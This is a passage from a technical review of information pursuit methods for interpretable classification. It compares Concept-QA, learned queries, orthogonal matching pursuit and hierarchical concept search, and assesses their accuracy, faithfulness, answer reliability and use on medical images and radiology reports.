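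Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024), in *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, showed how this affects an explanation. They trained V-IP on CLIP scores, rescaled so that zero is the average over all images and concepts, and ran it on a photograph of a bison. The first query was whether an "ingredients label" is present, and the answer was −1.35. The second was about dorsal fins. After 11 queries the posterior was concentrated on three mammals (the bison, the bighorn and the Arabian camel), but the next query was about shrimp.

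In their diagnosis, a history is interpretable only if the user can look at any image and tell whether it fits that history. People can tell whether a photograph shows a mammal, but not whether it scores −1.35 for "ingredients label", so they can't follow why the next question was about dorsal fins.

When the researchers hand-checked answers produced by the obvious fix, which is to count every score above zero as a yes, only 51–58% were right, depending on the dataset.

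Their remedy, Concept-QA, is a small network that takes CLIP's embeddings of an image and a concept and answers yes or no. It needs training labels, and these come from GPT and CLIP together:

1. For every class and concept, GPT states whether the concept is salient for recognising the class, with "yes", "no" or "depends".
2. If GPT answers "no", the label is "no" for every image of that class. A garment, for example, is unlikely to be part of a picture of a tiger.
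3. If GPT answers "yes" or "depends", CLIP decides from the image. Some tigers are white, so the concept "white" requires a look.

For an image $x$ of class $y$, the training label is the probability

$$\hat P(\text{yes} \mid x,y) = P_{\text{GPT}}(\text{yes} \mid y)\; P_{\text{CLIP}}(\text{yes} \mid x)$$

The first factor is 0 if GPT answered "no" and 1 otherwise. The second is the CLIP score, rescaled within each image so that the best-matching concept gets 1 and the worst gets 0. After training, Concept-QA takes only the image and the concept as input, though it may have learned to recognise the tiger first and base its answer on that.

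The recipe assumes that each picture has one main object, which is why Chattopadhyay and colleagues limit it to image classification. A training label of "no" also doesn't guarantee that something is absent from the picture. If a tiger photograph includes someone's jacket, the label for "a garment" is still "no".

The researchers checked the answers against at least 2,000 image–concept pairs per dataset that they labelled themselves. The table also gives the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of the network's "yes" answers are right and it finds most of the concepts that are present. The last column is for a linear classifier applied to CLIP's image embedding, without concepts.

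| Images | Queries in set | Answers correct | F1 | Average queries asked | Label accuracy | Label accuracy with all answers | CLIP without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 128 | 80% | 0.62 | 5.5 | 95.6% | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 824 | 80% | 0.38 | 21.3 | 77.3% | 80.2% | 83.1% |
| Bird species | 208 | 80% | 0.54 | 24.7 | 67.0% | 70.8% | 80.0% |
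| Places365 (scenes) | 2,207 | 83% | 0.45 | 32.1 | 46.5% | 51.5% | 55.1% |
| ImageNet | 4,523 | 87% | 0.56 | 49.6 | 68.2% | 73.8% | 80.2% |

The share of correct answers overstates how well a model does, because the right answer is usually "no". One version of BLIP-2, a much larger model that answers questions about images, was right on 86% of the CIFAR-100 pairs but had an F1 of 0.07, so it must have missed nearly every concept present. Concept-QA is clearly better, but an F1 between 0.38 and 0.62 means that its "yes" answers are often wrong, that it misses many concepts, or both.

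The best BLIP-2 version was about as accurate as Concept-QA on most datasets, but better on scenes and worse on birds. It took 1.52 seconds per answer, compared with 0.04 for Concept-QA. The researchers estimated that one pass of V-IP training over ImageNet would have taken more than 4,000 GPU hours with BLIP-2 supplying the answers. It took half an hour with Concept-QA.

Concept-QA also gave shorter chains than CLIP scores for the same accuracy in nearly every comparison. Still, fifty queries is a lot to read for one ImageNet photograph. Automation also seems to lower accuracy and lengthen the chains. On the bird images, the expert attributes had given 76.7% accuracy after 14.7 queries, compared with 67.0% after 24.7 with the automated method. The two experiments used different image networks, so the queries may account for only part of that difference.

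### Learning the queries from data

A language model writes its list of queries without seeing the training images. Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, made the queries trainable. In their method, a query is a direction $w$ and a threshold $b$ in CLIP's embedding space. The answer is "yes" if the image embedding's dot product with $w$ exceeds $b$. Training first improves the querier and classifier for the current queries, then adjusts the queries so that the classifier does better on the histories the querier selects, and repeats. Training everything at once worked considerably worse, probably because the querier needs time to adapt whenever the queries change.

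On CIFAR-10, the learned queries reached 95% accuracy after four answers, where GPT-3's queries with raw CLIP scores reached 80%.

Kolek and colleagues insisted on yes/no answers because a raw score can carry more information than whether a concept is present. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, and a single yes/no answer can lead to only two predictions, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%. When they let the learned queries return raw scores, accuracy after one answer was above 50%, which means one score distinguished at least five classes. No single concept could do that. Even with GPT-3's readable phrases, one raw score gave 25% accuracy, so those scores also carried more than the presence or absence of the named concept.

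In the 2023 version, the learned queries had no names, so the researchers described them by looking at which classes fell on each side. They described the first query as animals versus vehicles, and a later one as "hoofed animals" because deer and horses got a yes. Those names are reasonable guesses, but they are post-hoc explanations, which information pursuit was supposed to avoid.

The version published in 2025 ties every query to words. It builds a large list of short phrases from the GPT-written query sets and from phrases that a language model wrote based on image captions. Whenever training moves a query, the method replaces it with the nearest phrase on the list. On bird species, with 100 queries allowed, phrases with yes/no answers reached 74.5% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for queries free to point in any direction and 81.7% for phrases with raw scores as answers. On a collection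 of car models, restricting queries to phrases did not reduce accuracy (82.4% against 82.1%), but raw scores would have added almost five points. On the harder datasets, then, most of the accuracy lost to readability comes from the yes/no answers.

Some phrases in the learned sets are readable but make poor queries, such as "freight maul" and "zebra stripes shining." The answers also come from thresholding CLIP scores, a method that did little better than chance in the Concept-QA checks, although a better threshold may help. For a builder, the learned set is perhaps most useful as a list of suggestions for a person to edit.

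### Describing the image with a few concepts

V-IP has to learn from a vast number of possible histories, and training it on ImageNet took about four days. Chattopadhyay, Pilgrim and Vidal (2023), in *Information Maximization Perspective of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit with Applications to Explainable AI*, tried a method that needs no trained querier. Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) is an older signal-processing algorithm that approximates a signal by a weighted sum of a few items from a fixed dictionary. Here the signal is an image's CLIP embedding $x$, and the dictionary holds the embeddings $d_j$ of concept phrases, all scaled to length one. At the start, all of $x$ is unexplained. OMP then repeats three steps:

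1. It picks the concept whose embedding has the largest dot product, ignoring the sign, with the unexplained part $r$.
2. It recomputes the weights of all the concepts picked so far, so that their weighted sum comes as close as possible to $x$.
3. It subtracts that sum from $x$, which gives the new $r$.

This is almost a case of IP, but the game is an odd one. Draw a random vector $Z$ with independent standard normal entries. The quantity to predict is the dot product $\langle x, Z\rangle$, and the answer to the query for concept $j$ is $\langle d_j, Z\rangle$. All these numbers are jointly Gaussian, so the entropy that remains after any set of answers depends only on the length of the unexplained part:

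$$h = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\big(2\pi e\,\|r\|^2\big)$$

Reducing uncertainty is therefore the same as explaining more of the image. In this game IP picks the concept with the largest value of

$$\frac{|\langle d_j^{\perp},\, r\rangle|}{\|d_j^{\perp}\|}$$

where $d_j^{\perp}$ is the part of $d_j$ that the earlier concepts can't express. OMP uses the same expression without the division. The two methods agree on the first pick, and on later ones whenever all the candidates overlap equally with the concepts already chosen.

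Otherwise, OMP and IP can pick different concepts. Suppose the first concept lies along the first axis and the unexplained part is $r = (0, 2, 1.5)$. Candidate A is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and candidate B is $(0, 0, 1)$. Their dot products with $r$ are 1.2 and 1.5, so OMP picks B. Most of A repeats the first concept, but IP divides A's dot product by the length of its new part, $(0, 0.6, 0)$. This gives A a score of 1.2/0.6 = 2, so IP picks A. The remaining unexplained part has length 1.5, compared with 2 if B is picked. In simulations with random dictionaries, the two rules recovered the right combination about equally often.

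The game doesn't use the label, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier to predict it from the weights. For a photograph of a tiger, the nine chosen concepts included "black and white striped fur" with a positive weight, and "salty flavor" and "witch" with negative ones. Finding ten concepts for every image in the ImageNet training set took about six hours, and finding 50 took about 40 hours. On most datasets the method was more accurate than V-IP at the same explanation length, but V-IP did better on birds, and it used raw CLIP scores as answers in this comparison.

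OMP treats the dictionary as a flat list, so it can describe a cat as both an animal and a vehicle. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) arranges the concepts in a tree and stores the difference between each concept's embedding and its parent's. The embedding of "cat" is then the sum of "animal", "mammal minus animal" and "cat minus mammal". The search starts at the top and can move only to a child of the current concept. It keeps several partial paths, up to 32 in the paper's tests, so that one early mistake doesn't ruin the result.

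For ImageNet they used WordNet, a database of English word meanings, which gave a tree with 14 levels and up to 25 children per concept. The method's geometry requires each step from parent to child to be at right angles to the parent, so that moving to a more specific concept doesn't change the general one. A tree this size needs at least 38 dimensions to meet that requirement. CLIP has 768, and the measured angles were close to right angles.

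Nguyen and colleagues scored each method by how many of its concepts lay on a correct path through the tree, and how much of that path it found. Their method scored highest on both measures on ImageNet, on CIFAR-100 with a five-level tree, and on a small ImageNet subset with a four-level tree. It also predicted labels more accurately than the other interpretable methods when there were only a few ImageNet images per class. The comparison favours it somewhat, since a search confined to valid paths can't mix animals with vehicles. An explanation such as "animal, mammal, cat" places the image in a taxonomy but doesn't describe anything visible in it. The user has to infer that the step from "bear" to "polar bear" may stand for white fur.

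With either version, the user loses much of what a chain of yes/no answers provides. Nobody can check a weight for "witch" or a score of −1.35 for "ingredients label" against the photograph. In OMP, the weights also change as concepts are added, so a weight can't be interpreted on its own. There is no posterior after each step to show which answer ruled out which label. The concepts are chosen to best reconstruct the embedding, and may not be the ones that separate a tiger from a leopard.

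OMP also needs the complete embedding of the image before it can pick its first concept, so it can't decide what a doctor should ask a patient next. V-IP can choose each question using only the answers so far, which a person could supply one at a time.

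## Judging the predictions and the explanations

Anyone planning to rely on an information pursuit system should first check whether its predictions are accurate, its chains are short enough to read, each prediction depends only on its chain, the answers in the chain are correct, and the chain is useful to a person. The later the item in this list, the less published evidence there is on it.

### Accuracy and length

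For their 2022 results, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the same probability model on the short chain and on the answers to every query. The difference between the two results is the accuracy lost by stopping early. The rest of the gap in accuracy between the short chain and an unrestricted network comes mostly from the query set.

| Task | Average queries | IP | Same model, all answers | Best network, raw input | Points lost by stopping early | Other points lost |
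|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 5.2 | 96.78% | 99.05% | 99.83% | 2.27 | 0.78 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 12.9 | 91.02% | 94.25% | 98.83% | 3.23 | 4.58 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 14.5 | 85.60% | 87.56% | 96.70% | 1.96 | 9.14 |
| Bird species | 14.7 | 76.73% | 76.80% | 82.70% | 0.07 | 5.90 |
| News topics | 199.3 | 71.21% | 71.72% | 86.45% | 0.51 | 14.73 |

On birds and news, stopping early loses almost no accuracy, so a builder who wants more needs better queries or more reliable answers. On MNIST, most of the loss comes from stopping after about five patches, and a stricter stopping rule could recover much of it. IP also beat an ordinary decision tree built on the same queries, by 5 to 13 points across the tasks. On birds, IP probably trails the best classifiers by more than the table shows, since specialised bird classifiers had already passed 90% accuracy by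 2022.

The 199 queries per news item are hard to defend as an explanation. For the travel item with 125 queries, Chattopadhyay and colleagues displayed only the 20 that had changed the posterior most. The word "eat" first pointed to food and wellness, then later words moved the posterior to travel. A person can follow these 20 lines, but they are a summary made afterwards. The other 105 answers also affected the posterior, so the prediction is no longer guaranteed to rest on the displayed answers alone.

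A list of the query words that appear in an item is also a complete record, and a shorter one. It has about nine words on average and implies the answer to every query, so a reader would learn more from it than from 199 answers. IP keeps the number of queries low, but when nearly every answer is "no", that number is a poor measure of how much a person has to read.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared IP's chains with post-hoc explanations of the same length from Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP, which score each pixel by its contribution to a network's output. For each image, they selected the highest-scoring 3×3 patches, as many as IP had used, and had a generative model predict the label from those patches alone. They tried both signed and absolute scores, and the table gives results for the signed scores, which did better in every case.

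| Task | IP | Integrated Gradients | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.78% | 78.48% | 87.98% |
| KMNIST | 91.02% | 84.87% | 88.90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.60% | 78.49% | 88.36% |

This test measures whether the patches are enough to predict the label, not whether they show what the network relied on. It also favours IP, which chose its patches using this kind of model and stopped once the model was confident. DeepSHAP has a different advantage, because it uses the whole image and the network's prediction before choosing any patches. That may be why it outperformed IP on clothing. Its patches gave higher accuracy there than the generative model reached with every patch (87.56%), which suggests that DeepSHAP selected evidence for the network's prediction and left out evidence against it.

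### Does the prediction depend only on the chain?

The argument for faithfulness is that the classifier receives only the chain of queries and answers, so two inputs with the same chain must get the same prediction. A builder can test this by editing an image without changing the answers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the query-answer pairs completely explain the prediction.

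A language model's written reasoning, often called chain-of-thought, isn't guaranteed to include everything its answer is based on. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the model bases its final answer on both the input and the reasoning it has written. If asked whether a radiology report indicates pneumonia, it could write a paragraph about the lungs but base its answer on a phrase in the report that the paragraph never mentions. IP's classifier can't do this because it never sees the report.

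However, the answerer receives the whole input and is usually an opaque network. In the bird experiment, the original attribute annotations were noisy, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half the photographs of a species showed black wings, every photograph of that species was labelled "black wings", even one where a branch hid the wings. The training labels thus depended only on the species, so a network could fit them perfectly by recognising the species and looking up its attributes, without using the wings in the photograph.

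The explanation would then present the yellow belly as evidence for a flycatcher, even though the answerer had reported a yellow belly because it recognised a flycatcher. The last step would still be faithful, since the classifier did use that answer. Nobody has shown that the bird answerer works this way, but the training labels do nothing to discourage it. Concept-QA, the yes/no answerer for CLIP concepts, has a similar weakness.

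Research on concept bottleneck models gives some reason for concern. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and colleagues described "leakage", where the scores for named concepts also carry other information that helps predict the label. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu and colleagues used post-hoc methods to see which pixels affected each concept score, and found that these pixels often had no meaningful connection to the concept. This evidence shares the general weaknesses of post-hoc methods, but it adds to the concern.

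Yes/no answers limit leakage but don't prevent it over a whole chain. Eight yes/no answers can form 256 patterns, more than enough to identify one of 200 species, and the average bird chain has almost 15 answers. Covering the belly in the photograph and seeing whether the answer about it changes tests for leakage more directly. Atypical birds are also useful test cases, because an answerer that infers the colour from the species will report the usual colour instead of the visible one.

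Good evidence supports Vidal's objection that a linear classifier is too simple for the last step of a concept bottleneck model, which predicts the label from the concepts. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) gave classifiers perfect information about the shapes and colours in simple images and tested whether they could detect when exactly one shape was blue. A linear classifier was right 67.7% of the time and a small neural network 98.2%.

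A nonlinear last step avoids that limit, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues objected in 2022 that it leaves a concept bottleneck model with a black box. V-IP has one too, since its querier and classifier are both deep networks. The user knows which answers went in, but not how the network combined them.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues reply that the chain contains everything that affected the prediction, and that the user can watch the posterior after each answer. In one MNIST example, the first patch showed a vertical stroke near the centre, and most of the probability went to 1. The next patch, about three pixels lower, showed a horizontal stroke, and the probability moved to 2, 3, 6 and 8. After four patches, the model gave the correct digit, 6, a probability of more than 90%.

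This is an advantage over a single list of weights, but the posterior shows only that an answer mattered, not why. A field guide can supply the reason for birds, but for patches even Chattopadhyay and colleagues had to guess. They suggested that the first patch "perhaps" pointed to 1 because few other digits have a vertical stroke there.

### Are the answers correct?

Medical applications make the quality of the answers especially important. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *IP-CRR*, used V-IP to classify written chest radiology reports. They built the system in four steps:

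1. They extracted more than 590,000 short facts from over 220,000 reports, using a small language model trained on examples from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.
2. They grouped similar facts and kept one representative from each group. After they removed near-duplicates, 520 facts remained, such as "increased bibasilar opacities". Each fact became a query.
3. Flan-T5-large, a general language model, read each report and answered "yes", "no" or "unknown" to each query.
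4. They trained a querier and a classifier on these answers, each a five-layer network. The system stops at 85% confidence or after 200 queries.

The "unknown" option matters because a report may not mention the heart at all, even though the heart is visible in the X-ray.

The main comparison used average precision, which is 1 when a system ranks every report with the condition above every report without it. The IP-CRR scores use the answers to all 520 queries, so they measure how well the full query set can predict the condition. Short chains of queries may do worse. CXR-BERT is a language model specialised for chest X-ray reports.

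| Condition | Flan-T5 asked directly | Concept bottleneck | IP-CRR | CXR-BERT, fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.527 | 0.947 | 0.972 | 0.984 |
| Calcification of the aorta | 0.073 | 0.345 | 0.578 | 0.992 |
| Support devices | 0.445 | 0.934 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.380 | 0.791 | 0.892 | 0.964 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.616 | 0.874 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Pneumonia | 0.190 | 0.432 | 0.468 | 0.641 |

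On all six conditions, IP-CRR did better than the concept bottleneck but worse than the fully fine-tuned model. It trailed the fine-tuned model most on calcification of the aorta. The fine-tuned model was nearly perfect on that condition, so the reports contain the necessary information, and IP-CRR must lose it in the 520 facts, Flan-T5's answers or the final classifier. For lung opacity, chains of 30 queries already reached an average precision of nearly 0.95.

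Ge and colleagues say that it would be infeasible for radiologists to label every answer, and they don't report how often Flan-T5 was right on a sample of answers. Their opening example suggests that they should have checked. The report in it mentions a catheter, stable mediastinal contours (the outline of the central chest), normal blood vessels and clear lungs, but not the size or shape of the heart. Yet Flan-T5 answered "yes" to "normal shape heart?" and "no" to "slightly enlarged heart contour?", when both answers should arguably have been "unknown". The system then predicted with 99% confidence that the heart was not enlarged, which was correct but based partly on statements that aren't in the report.

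The example is also nearly circular, because asking about an enlarged heart contour is almost the same as asking for the label. Facts extracted from reports will often restate the diagnosis, so for each condition, a builder should remove the queries that restate it.

Nahiduzzaman, Tennakoon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Medical Image Analysis*, tried to keep doubtful answers out of the chain. Ordinary V-IP can learn that a query is unreliable in general, but not that its answer is doubtful for a particular image, which might be blurred, for example. Their system estimates the uncertainty of every answer and makes the querier skip those above a threshold. One version measures uncertainty by entropy and skips answers above 0.95 bits, where the probability of "yes" is between roughly 37% and 63%. The other uses Monte Carlo dropout,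 which runs the answering network many times with random parts switched off, and combines how undecided the individual runs are with how much they disagree.

The table shows results for the Monte Carlo version on three skin image datasets and one breast ultrasound dataset (BrEaST). The "wrong answers removed" column comes from an idealised system that is given which answers are wrong and skips exactly those.

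| Images | Concept bottleneck | V-IP | Uncertain answers skipped | Wrong answers removed | Queries, V-IP | Queries, with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt | 82.0% | 81.8% | 83.5% | 92.3% | 26.8 | 23.7 |
| SkinCon | 75.0% | 74.8% | 75.8% | 76.6% | 17.9 | 14.9 |
| BrEaST | 85.9% | 87.6% | 88.1% | 89.4% | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| PH2 | 92.0% | 88.0% | 92.1% | 92.5% | 8.0 | 6.3 |

Skipping uncertain answers raised accuracy over V-IP on all four datasets and shortened the chains on three. The gains were modest, and accuracy on the two smallest datasets, BrEaST and PH2, varied by several points between runs. But skipping lowered the F1 score compared with V-IP on Derm7pt and SkinCon, and the concept bottleneck ranked cases better than the skipping method did on PH2 and SkinCon.

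Nahiduzzaman and colleagues argue that better uncertainty estimates would add little because their system is already close to the idealised one. That seems wrong for Derm7pt, where nearly nine points separate the two. An extended version of their method, whose querier learns to prefer reliable queries, supports this doubt. It reached 90.4% on Derm7pt with chains of about the same length, though it needs the correct concept labels during training.

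Skipping also weakens the faithfulness argument. In ordinary V-IP, the earlier answers determine the next query, so the choice of query gives the classifier no new information. Here the choice also depends on which answers are uncertain, which the system determines from the whole image. If blurry images are more common for one diagnosis, the classifier could learn from which queries were skipped, and the user wouldn't see this in the chain. Listing the skipped queries alongside the chain would at least show the user that information.

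### When the selector sees everything

This problem is more serious when a network receives all the evidence before choosing what to show, as in the Neural Concept Verifier. A network called Merlin receives the scores for every concept and selects a small set of concepts, and a second network, Arthur, predicts the label from that set alone. Merlin could use its selection as a code, for example by selecting "banana" whenever the photograph shows a tiger. A third network, Morgana, is meant to discourage this by selecting concepts that will mislead Arthur. If "banana" comes to mean "tiger", Morgana can select it for a photograph of a lion. Arthur can also give no answer. V-IP doesn't need this safeguard because its querier receives only the history.

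Turan and colleagues report that their Neural Concept Verifier reached 83.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100 using 32 concepts, compared with about 60% for V-IP after seven queries about image patches. They stress that this isn't a controlled comparison. V-IP with Concept-QA is a closer match because it also uses concepts, and it reached 77.3% after about 21 yes/no answers. On ImageNet, it reached 68.2% with about 50 answers, slightly above the Neural Concept Verifier's 67.0% with 32 concepts. The Neural Concept Verifier also has the advantage of using raw CLIP scores instead of yes/no answers. These results don't show that either method is better overall.

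Turan and colleagues also report "soundness", the share of images on which Arthur either gives the right label or declines to answer when Morgana selects the concepts. It was above 99.9% on both datasets. Soundness means little without accuracy, since an earlier pixel-based version scored 96.3% on CIFAR-100 while labelling only 15.3% of images correctly. The soundness score also covers only the attacks that Morgana learned to make.

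### Does the chain help anyone?

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) offers a testable definition of interpretability. A model is interpretable to a user if the user, given the same inputs, reaches the same result. The model and the user must therefore also apply concept names to the same things. If the answerer answers "yes" to "yellow belly" for birds that a person would call buff, the person may reach a different result from the model even though every line of the chain is readable.

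For information pursuit, the test would be to show people a chain without the predicted label and ask them to choose the label. A birdwatcher with a field guide could probably do this for the flycatcher. It is much less clear that anyone could do it from a list of 199 words, most of them absent from the text, or from CLIP scores. If people chose the right label, that would show they can follow the chain, but not that it improves their decisions.

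Neither Ge and colleagues nor Nahiduzzaman and colleagues report a study with clinicians. Both groups present their explanations as a way to increase trust, but they measure accuracy and chain length instead. Nahiduzzaman and colleagues also measure how well uncertainty predicts wrong answers. A useful study would give some clinicians only the prediction and others the chain as well, and would include cases where the system is wrong. The chain is worth having if it helps clinicians reject the wrong predictions without making them reject more of the right ones. For radiology reports, the study should also include a group that reads only the report, because the report in Ge and colleagues' example is a few sentences long and a chain of 30 queries would take longer to read.
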